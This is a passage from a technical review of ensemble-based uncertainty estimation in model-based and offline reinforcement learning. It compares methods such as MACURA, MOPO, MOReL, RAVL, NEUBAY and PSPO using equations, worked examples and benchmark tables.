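$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\,p(D\mid w)$$

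where $w$ stands for the network's weights, $p(w)$ is the prior (what seemed plausible before any data) and $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the recorded data given those weights. An ensemble doesn't sample from this distribution. Each member minimises a loss, and the members differ only because of their initial weights, the order of their data and any resampling.

A linear model shows what these sources can and can't do. Suppose each member predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero throughout the data. Training moves $w_1$ to its best value in every member but leaves $w_2$ at its initial value, because $w_2$ doesn't affect predictions on the data. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions at $x_2=5$ have a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing the initial standard deviation to 0.01 reduces this to 0.05. The members disagree where they should, on inputs unlike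 the data, but the amount of disagreement depends on the scale of the initial weights, which programmers usually choose to make training work.

The members also agree completely about $w_1$, even if the data are noisy and the posterior would leave some uncertainty about it. Bootstrap resampling restores that uncertainty, but it only redraws recorded transitions, so if the dataset contains no falls, the resamples won't either.

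More data should reduce disagreement, but here too disagreement matches a posterior imperfectly. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole dataset does not change the spread of predictions from dropout with a fixed rate. The same holds for an ensemble trained without resampling, such as ME-TRPO's, if training converges fully, because copying every transition leaves the average loss unchanged. This is harmless in a deterministic simulator, where an exact repeat adds no information, but repeated noisy measurements are informative and should reduce disagreement.

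More data won't remove some errors. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. If a network is too small to represent a foot strike, training on ten thousand more recorded strikes will bring all the ensemble members to much the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement will vanish even though the error remains.

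### The case for deep ensembles

The practical case for using disagreement to detect model error rests on tests of prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it letters. Any digit is a wrong answer for a letter, so a good method should be unsure. The ensemble's uncertainty on letters rose as it gained members, and much faster than with dropout. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so their disagreement was lowest on an input they all got wrong.

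They also tested calibration on a dataset of song release years, using five networks that each predicted a single value. Intervals based on the networks' disagreement should have contained 80% of the true values but contained only 20%. If the errors are normally distributed, the disagreement was about a fifth as large as the typical error. ME-TRPO and MB-MPO use deterministic networks like these.

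The comparison is somewhat unfair to disagreement, which isn't meant to cover noise in the data. When the networks also predicted a variance, the intervals were well calibrated. Negative log-likelihood, the loss that PETS also uses, shows how much of the improvement came from the variance output (lower is better):

| Dataset | Five networks, no variance | One network with variance | Five networks with variance |
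|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Building energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Power plant output | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |

Adding four more networks to one that already predicts variance helps little, similar to the result of the PETS ablation. However, these test points resemble the training data, so disagreement between the networks was of little use. In a separate test using 20 points from a cubic curve, the ensemble helped most far from the data.

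Random initial weights can be enough to produce variety in an ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers and counted the test images on which two networks gave different labels. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, as did variants made by altering one trained network with dropout or one of three other methods. Networks trained from different initial weights disagreed far more at a given accuracy, and the gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

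The proposed explanation is that each training run ends at a different function that fits the data well, while popular methods for approximating a posterior explore only the neighbourhood of one such function. This is a good reason to prefer an ensemble to dropout as a source of variety. But the experiment measures how much the networks differ, not whether they differ most where they are wrong.

### Giving an ensemble a prior

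Osband and colleagues object that an ensemble approximates a posterior but has no proper way to include a prior. If an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. The members then agree because they generalised in the same way from the same uninformative data.

One way to keep ensemble members from agreeing where they lack data is to give each member a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the data. Near the data, all the sums have to match the same observations, so the members agree. Elsewhere, the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ.

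For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that this gives exact draws from the posterior. Each member's weights are

$$\tilde\theta+\arg\min_\theta\left[\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-(f_{\tilde\theta}+f_\theta)(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is a random draw from the prior, which has variance $\lambda$, and $\tilde y_i$ is the recorded target plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In the earlier example, nothing in the data constrains $w_2$, so the trained part of that weight stays at zero and the fixed part determines the prediction. The spread at $x_2=5$ then comes from a deliberately chosen prior.

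The main experiment used a game on an $N\times N$ grid in which only one of $2^N$ action sequences earns the reward, and each step towards it carries a small penalty. Each ensemble had 20 members that estimated future reward. All the ensembles did much better than an agent that explored at random, but only the one with fixed random networks solved large grids, up to $N=60$. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. On a cart-pole task that gave a reward only when the pole was upright and centred, the ensemble with fixed random networks was the only method tested that earned a positive reward.

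These are strong results about exploration, and they show that the members of an ordinary ensemble can disagree too little on inputs absent from their training data. They are less informative about policy exploitation, because the networks estimated rewards rather than next states and the agent used disagreement to explore. A fixed random network also creates disagreement whether or not the trained network is wrong, and its size is one more setting to tune. In a dynamics model, it would mostly help against one failure, in which all the members extrapolate confidently in the same way.

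### The case against

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) accepts that ensembles improve predictions but disputes that their uncertainty estimates are good because their members are diverse. It compares ensembles of image classifiers with single, larger networks of similar accuracy and finds that the larger networks reproduce the benefits usually credited to ensembles. Diversity among the members added little to the detection of unfamiliar images. An ensemble's performance on shifted data could be roughly predicted from its performance on ordinary data, as a single network's can.

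*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) supplies a mathematical version of this criticism. It studies random-feature models, which are networks with a fixed random hidden layer and a trained output layer. When such models have more weights than data points, the average of infinitely many of them makes the same prediction everywhere as a single model of infinite width. Write $f_k$ for one member's prediction and $f_\infty$ for that of the infinitely wide model. Since the members average to $f_\infty$, their variance is

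$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_k-f_\infty)^2\big]$$

This is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if its network were made infinitely wide. Wider members disagree less even where there are no data, although widening them adds no information about those regions.

ME-TRPO's networks have far more weights than data points at first, but the theorem doesn't cover them because every layer is trained. As in the linear example, parts of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged can make the trained networks disagree in unfamiliar states. Disagreement can still be useful despite the theorem, since a prediction that would change a lot in a larger network probably shouldn't be trusted. The danger is in assuming that predictions are accurate because the networks agree.

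Despite this criticism, Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty estimates. They also rate some single networks highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These networks measure how far an input lies from the training data and need much less computation than ensembles. Their survey deals mainly with classification, where nobody is searching for inputs that the model misjudges.

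### PETS: plots of predictions

Chua and colleagues' sine-wave example shows that disagreement can behave as intended, but the example involves no optimiser. A planner that chose the input with the highest predicted value might well choose a point where both networks' predictions were too high, and the plot doesn't show whether this would happen.

Chua and colleagues also plotted their model's one-step predictions after 100 trials of cart-pole, a real control task. They sorted the recorded transitions by the pole's true angular velocity and added bars of two standard deviations to the predictions. The bars were narrow at common velocities and wider at extreme ones, where data were scarcer. However, the networks had trained on these transitions. The bars also include the variance that each network predicts, so they don't isolate disagreement.

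Another plot shows the squared error and negative log-likelihood of half-cheetah models from ten stages of learning, between trial 10 and trial 100, on the trajectories from every trial. This test comes closer to the states that matter, because an early model had to predict behaviour that the planner chose later, using better models. Negative log-likelihood is sensitive to confident errors, but it too mixes disagreement with predicted variance. None of these plots gives a correlation between disagreement and error.

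### MACURA: stopping where the members disagree

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) compared disagreement with model error more directly. Its method, MACURA, is a variant of MBPO that replaces the fixed schedule of rollout lengths with a test at every step. A rollout stops when the disagreement reaches a threshold, or after ten steps.

MACURA measures disagreement by comparing the predicted distributions of every pair of members and averaging the results. For two members that predict means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for a single quantity, with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the measure works out as

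$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

The measure gives disagreement between the members' means relative to the noise they predict. If the means differ by 0.2, its value is 0.5 when $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.02 when $\sigma=0.5$. This makes sense if the predicted variance is right, but predicting too much variance away from the data would hide real disagreement.

The threshold is

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k$$

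where $K$ is the number of rounds of imagined rollouts so far and $\hat u_k$ is the 95th percentile of disagreement at the first step of the rollouts in round $k$. Those steps start from recorded states, so they show what disagreement looks like on familiar ground. The factor $\xi$ sets how far beyond that a rollout may go. A theorem bounds the loss in real return as long as rollouts stay where the model's true error is small. The algorithm can't observe that error, so it uses disagreement instead.

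Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simulated pendulum with known dynamics to check whether disagreement can stand in for true error. A fixed controller produced ten runs of 170 steps from the same starting state, which trace a spiral when plotted by angle and velocity. They trained an ensemble on these runs, then calculated its disagreement and true error at each point of an even grid covering the whole range of states, and drew a heat map of each. Disagreement and error were low in the same areas, near the spiral, and higher away from it.

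This is evidence for the first requirement, that disagreement be high where error is high, because it compares disagreement with actual error across many states outside the data. But the comparison is by eye, without a correlation coefficient, and disagreement and error might rise together only because both depend on distance from the data.

The error measure also has a ceiling. It scores how little the predicted and true distributions overlap, and the pendulum's angle has random noise of only 0.001 radians. If the model estimates that noise correctly, errors of 0.01 radians and 1 radian both score close to the maximum. The map can therefore separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, but not small errors from the huge ones that would give an optimiser the most reward.

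The states were also taken from an even grid rather than chosen by an optimiser, and the action at each one came from the controller that had produced the data. A policy trained in the model would have tried other actions and concentrated on the states where the model predicted the most reward.

A second pair of maps shows that whether an ensemble's disagreement reflects the true error at a given state can depend on the formula used to compute it. M2AC, an earlier method, measures disagreement by comparing one randomly chosen member with the rest combined. Applied to the same ensemble, this measure was much noisier. It was also low around the upright position, which the controller was trying to reach, even though the true error there was high.

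### Evidence from states that the policy visits

Training runs include states that a policy has chosen, but they test disagreement only indirectly. On the humanoid, MACURA worked well with its own disagreement measure, and it still worked, though less well, with two simpler measures based on variance. With M2AC's measure, it reached a return of about 7,000 and then diverged. A badly chosen measure thus let harmful predictions through, which suggests that the better measures excluded at least some of them.

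Raising the threshold $\xi$ too far also made learning unstable, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to exploitation. This is consistent with predictions being worse where the models disagree more. But a higher threshold also makes rollouts longer, and errors accumulate over longer rollouts even if disagreement is unrelated to model error. Setting $\xi$ too low also caused instability, as a strict limit did with Infoprop.

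The best value of $\xi$ ranged from 0.3 on the walker to 30 on the hopper. On the walker, even the disagreement typical of recorded states was too much for stable learning, while the hopper tolerated far more. The critic's need for varied data may explain part of this range, but the range is still hard to reconcile with a fixed relationship between disagreement and harmful error. A threshold that works on one task is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for another.

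Frauenknecht and colleagues also recorded the average disagreement in imagined rollouts on the walker. It was highest for MBPO and much lower for MACURA early in training. MACURA discards predictions with high disagreement, so the lower average shows that its stopping rule works as designed, but not that the remaining predictions were more accurate. The researchers add that an average is a poor guide to rare, very bad predictions, which in their experience strongly affect learning.

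MACURA's higher returns are also confounded by a difference in exploration noise. In the main comparison, MACURA explored with a type of random noise that MBPO didn't use. When MBPO used the same noise, it could compete with MACURA in some environments.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (June 2026), Frauenknecht and colleagues state the optimistic position most plainly. They call disagreement a valid proxy for the model's error, provided the networks have enough capacity to represent the dynamics. Their direct evidence is the pendulum test. Requiring enough capacity rules out errors caused by networks being too small, but not errors that large networks share.

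The paper's stronger support comes from the Mini Wheelbot, a self-balancing unicycle robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real experience, using Infoprop to correct and stop its imagined rollouts. Its policy, trained on predictions that had passed a disagreement test, substantially outperformed a conventional planner with an engineered model on the real robot. However, new data from the robot was also added between rounds of training, so we can't tell from this result how many errors the disagreement test caught and how many were found only by running the robot.

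## Learning from a fixed dataset, where no new data can correct the model

In the 2018 methods, each new round of real data can correct model errors that the policy exploited despite the ensemble, so it is hard to judge how much the ensemble itself contributes.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as driving logs or medical records, and does not act in the real environment until training is over. Without new data to correct it, an error shared by all the ensemble members stays in the model throughout training, which gives the optimiser plenty of time to find it.

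### The same ensemble without fresh data

Most offline tests use D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets. The early experiments used four datasets for each of half-cheetah, hopper and walker. The "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a partly trained one. The "mixed" data contain everything a policy did while training up to a certain level, and half of the "medium-expert" data come from a fully trained policy. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

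*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) first ran MBPO on these recordings. This version kept MBPO's ensemble, per-step sampling and short rollouts, but trained the models only once. It averaged 23.5 over the 12 datasets, slightly below the 25.1 from imitating the recorded actions. On the medium-expert data for half-cheetah it scored 9.7, although half of those recordings show an expert running.

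An ensemble that worked well when new data could be collected was therefore not enough when the dataset was fixed. In a smaller comparison on two tasks, however, MBPO both with and without an ensemble did much better than SAC trained directly on the recorded data. Much of the benefit of learning a model offline therefore did not depend on using an ensemble.

### From averaging to a penalty

The natural explanation for MBPO's low scores was model exploitation, and the natural remedy was to make the policy pay for uncertainty. MOPO, which *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes as a single iteration of MBPO, replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

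$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a familiar stride has a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while an untried leap has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1.5. With $\lambda=5$, the penalised rewards are 2 for the stride and 0.5 for the leap, so the policy prefers the stride. With $\lambda=1$ they are 2.8 and 6.5, and the policy leaps.

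The theory behind the penalty requires $u$ to be at least as large as the true error everywhere. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalised return in the model is then never higher than the real return, so a policy cannot look better than it is. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\big[\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the real return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. The policy may leave the recorded data if the extra reward is worth the risk.

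The practical algorithm departs from this theory in both $\lambda$ and $u$. If $u$ measured the distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, and the discount factor were 0.99, $\lambda$ would be 99 times the largest possible reward under the theory. Yu and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5. For $u$, they used the largest standard deviation that any of the seven ensemble members predicts, which measures predicted noise. The penalty is therefore small when all the members predict little noise, even if their average predictions are far apart. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, but found it accurate enough to work well.

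MOPO averaged 36.7, scored 63.3 on the medium-expert half-cheetah data, and beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was the medium-expert hopper data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation 111.9. Both methods use an ensemble, so the improvement came from the penalty. MOPO could also outperform the recorded runs. Given data from an ant learning to run straight ahead and a new reward for running at a 30-degree angle, it earned 2,531, while the best recorded run earned 2,312 and MBPO earned 14.

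MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, ends an imagined rollout with a negative reward when the largest distance between any two members' predictions exceeds a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But MOReL's rule uses disagreement between members, whereas MOPO's penalty uses only the noise that the members predict.

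### Which measures track the errors that a policy exploits

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well uncertainty tracks model error in the states an optimised policy visits. They trained policies in the learned model without any penalty and selected the ones whose returns it overestimated most. Then they replayed the imagined rollouts in MuJoCo, step by step, to find the error of each prediction.

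For comparison, they measured errors on recordings made by other policies, which no optimiser had chosen. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the squared error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions exactly by error, and 0 means no relation.

| Uncertainty measure | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
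|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation, from noise and disagreement together | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One random member against the rest (M2AC) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Exploitation weakened the useful measures on half-cheetah, from about 0.8 to about 0.6, but made little difference on hopper. These results are better evidence for disagreement than the maps of the simulated pendulum, because here an optimiser had chosen the states. M2AC's measure, which also looked noisy on the pendulum, was almost unrelated to the error.

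The test is still somewhat easier than the real task because the policies trained without a penalty, so their training did not push them specifically toward errors that a penalty would miss.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detects the worst 1% of errors. The total standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen bad prediction than for a randomly chosen ordinary one 93% of the time. But its average precision, the share of flagged predictions that are actually bad, averaged over different thresholds, was only 0.25. Because bad predictions are rare, even a good detector flags mostly ordinary ones, and a policy that avoids whatever is flagged gives up reward in many states where the model is sound.

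The uncertainty measures tracked model error better than they tracked distance from the recorded data. An ensemble can therefore report low uncertainty in unfamiliar states. Its predictions there are sometimes accurate, which allows a policy to improve on the recorded behavior. Errors within a rollout spiked instead of growing steadily, and could fall again after a spike. Lu and colleagues concluded that longer rollouts with heavier penalties should work better than MOPO's rollouts of at most five steps.

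Using the total standard deviation as the penalty, with 20-step rollouts and the same settings for every dataset, raised the average score from 34.2 for a reimplementation of MOPO to 49.0. An automatic search that chose the settings separately for each dataset raised it to 65.2. The basic method had not changed, so nearly half of the final score came from changes to the uncertainty measure, the penalty weight and the rollout length. However, such a search needs scores from the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset would not have.

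The number of ensemble members had no consistent effect. Using more members to calculate the penalty improved the correlation in some settings and worsened it in others, and the search selected between 6 and 13 members out of a possible 15. One reason is that measures based on a maximum grow with the size of the ensemble. If the members' predictions of one quantity follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.5 with 15, even though the model is no less certain. The same $\lambda$ therefore gives a much heavier penalty with the larger ensemble.

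COMBO, published in 2021 by a group that included MOPO's first author, does not use uncertainty estimates. According to Lu and colleagues, this is because neural networks' uncertainty estimates are hard to calibrate, especially on inputs unlike their training data, and a policy trained in a model keeps producing such inputs. COMBO instead lowers the critic's value estimates for unfamiliar states and actions. It averaged 64.1 on the 12 datasets, compared with MOPO's published 36.7. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the improvement came from avoiding poor uncertainty estimates, from details of the code or from a weakness in penalised rewards. Their tuned version of MOPO did about as well as COMBO, so MOPO's badly chosen original settings probably explain much of the gap.

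### The edge-of-reach problem

If an uncertainty penalty works only by guarding against model errors, a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The table shows some of the results for MOBILE, a 2023 method with a disagreement-based penalty, and for RAVL, the paper's own alternative.

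| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's performance collapsed on most of the hopper and walker datasets when it was given a perfect model. The result also applies to MOPO and MOReL, because a perfect model of a deterministic simulator has no noise to predict and leaves no disagreement between ensemble members. The penalties in all three methods therefore become zero, and the methods become identical.

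The cause is the combination of short rollouts with a critic. As in MBPO, the critic learns partly from its own estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most one position per step, the recordings cover positions 0 to 10, and imagined rollouts start from recorded positions and last two steps. A rollout from position 10 can go to 11 and then to 12. The critic updates its values for positions 10 and 11, because the agent acts from both. But the agent can reach position 12 only at the end of a rollout, so it never acts from there, and the critic never updates its value for 12.

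Now suppose that all rewards are zero but the critic wrongly assigns a value of 100 to position 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of stepping right becomes 99 from position 11 and 98 from position 10. The error spreads back to position 0, where it is about 89, and the policy steps right from every position even though every predicted transition is correct. A neural critic also generalises between neighbouring states, so raising the values at 10 and 11 will probably raise the value at 12, and the estimates can grow without limit. An agent that ran full-length rollouts would eventually act from position 12, which would expose the error.

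Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states and give two further pieces of evidence that they cause the failure. When they ran the basic procedure on D4RL without a penalty, the critic's estimates rose above $10^{10}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, exploited rewards could explain this only if they reached about $10^8$ per step, but on the walker, the average reward in the learned model was 3.96, the same as in the true simulator. In a two-dimensional world they built with exact dynamics, cutting rollouts from 30 steps to 10 made the estimates explode. Supplying the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, eliminated the problem.

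Penalties probably help with this problem by accident. Model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both tend to increase with distance from the recorded data, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and a direct measure of the critic's uncertainty was between 0.27 and 0.49, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

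RAVL deals with the critic itself. It trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target for all of them:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_i Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

In states where the critics have been trained, their estimates are similar, so taking the minimum changes little. They have not been trained on edge-of-reach states, so their estimates there vary more and the lowest is likely to be well below the average. Taking the minimum applies the worst-member rule from the theory of ensembles to critics instead of dynamics models. With learned models, RAVL came close to MOBILE's scores without penalizing model uncertainty.

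These results mean that MOPO's improvement over MBPO in the earlier comparison does not measure how much harm model exploitation had done, because part of the improvement came from the penalty restraining the critic. The experiment with the true simulator cannot show how large that part was, because a perfect model has no errors for a penalty to guard against. RAVL also kept an ensemble of dynamics models in its runs with learned dynamics, so its success is evidence that the penalty is unnecessary, but not that the ensemble is.

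The problem does not carry over to the 2018 methods, because none of them trains a critic on its own estimates.

Sims and colleagues note that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, and that model errors could matter more elsewhere. In their tests on tasks where the agent receives only images, RAVL did better with an uncertainty penalty than without one. Models of physical robots are also likely to be less accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for these robots. It trains a model on a fixed dataset by making it predict from its own earlier predictions, then trains a policy using PPO with a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. MOPO based its penalty on predicted noise instead.

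### Long rollouts and no penalty

If short rollouts leave the critic's value estimates unreliable, longer ones should help, provided the model stays accurate. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) built NEUBAY on this idea in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. It goes back to maximising the average return over an ensemble, with no penalty. The ensemble has 100 members, each rollout uses one member throughout, and the policy uses the full history of the current run. This follows Ghosh and colleagues' argument that a policy should adapt as its observations reveal which dynamics apply.

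A penalty can stop an agent from discovering a better option. Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines, and the dataset covers only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a heavy penalty always plays the first machine, however good the second is. An agent that maximises its average return over many models of the second machine tries it, then keeps playing whichever machine pays more. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses a little by trying it.

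The critic matters less in long rollouts because its estimate enters the target only after $H$ steps, multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after five steps and less than 0.01 after 500. NEUBAY keeps long rollouts usable by normalising the signals inside its networks, which stops the predicted states from growing without bound. It also ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recorded data. Unlike MOReL, it adds no negative reward when it ends a rollout, and uses the critic to estimate the remaining return. On most tasks, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and on some at least 512.

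NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets for the three running robots, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. Changing one setting at a time gave these averages:

| Version of NEUBAY | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 members, no penalty, rollouts stop at the highest recorded disagreement | 80.1 |
| 20 members | 71.6 |
| 5 members | 65.9 |
| Small penalty (weight 0.2) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty (weight 5) | 57.4 |
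| Rollouts stop at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement | 45.1 |
| Rollouts stop at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 |

Ensemble size made more difference here than in the planning experiments of Lutter and colleagues, where going beyond five members added little. This may be because NEUBAY's rollouts are much longer, so small errors have more time to grow. NEUBAY also uses the ensemble to determine when to stop the rollouts as well as to generate them, and this ablation affects both. Ni and colleagues had also chosen the other settings using 100 members, which puts the smaller ensembles at a disadvantage.

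Stopping rollouts too early did the most damage, and the critic's estimates were then far too high, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. NEUBAY drops the penalty but still uses ensemble disagreement to end each rollout before the model becomes unreliable.

The average for the small penalty also combines very different results. On the medium hopper data, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues find that their method works best on low-quality data or data with moderate coverage, and worst on recordings that cover a narrow range of behaviour. They suggest this may be because the ensemble's models disagree too little about unrecorded actions.

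### Picking members out of the ensemble

NEUBAY gives all its members equal weight. PSPO, the method that Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, propose, trains a pool of 100 models, draws ten of them for use in policy training, and then weights those ten unequally. For each member $T$ it calculates a score $\mathcal F(T)$, the average squared gap between the critic's value for a state and action and the value implied by that member's prediction of the next state. A member's weight is proportional to

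$$e^{-\beta\,\mathcal F(T)}.$$

With $\beta=1$, as in the main experiments, if one member's score is 2 higher than another's, it gets about 14% of the other's weight. PSPO draws a member according to these weights at every step. It has no uncertainty penalty, but it deducts reward when the policy departs from the recorded behaviour.

Lin and colleagues tested PSPO on 18 D4RL datasets, where it averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the best of the other methods they tested. Giving the ten ensemble members equal weights cut the score by 68% on the medium hopper data but by only 4% on the medium walker data. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour cut the score by 13% on the hopper data and 9% on the walker data.

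The weights were often very uneven. Lin and colleagues calculated an effective number of members, which is ten when the weights are equal and one when a single member has all the weight. It stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 on half-cheetah and ranged from 3.3 to 7.5 on the hopper. So on half-cheetah, PSPO trained its policy on little more than one model at a time, and the ensemble served mainly as a set of candidates to choose from.

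Choosing members this way is risky because the score measures how well a member agrees with the critic rather than with the recorded data. If the critic overrates some state, a member with a matching error can gain weight. Lin and colleagues compared predicted with real returns during training, a check that the 2018 papers made only for a single model. The models consistently predicted higher returns than the policy earned, but the real return still rose almost without interruption.
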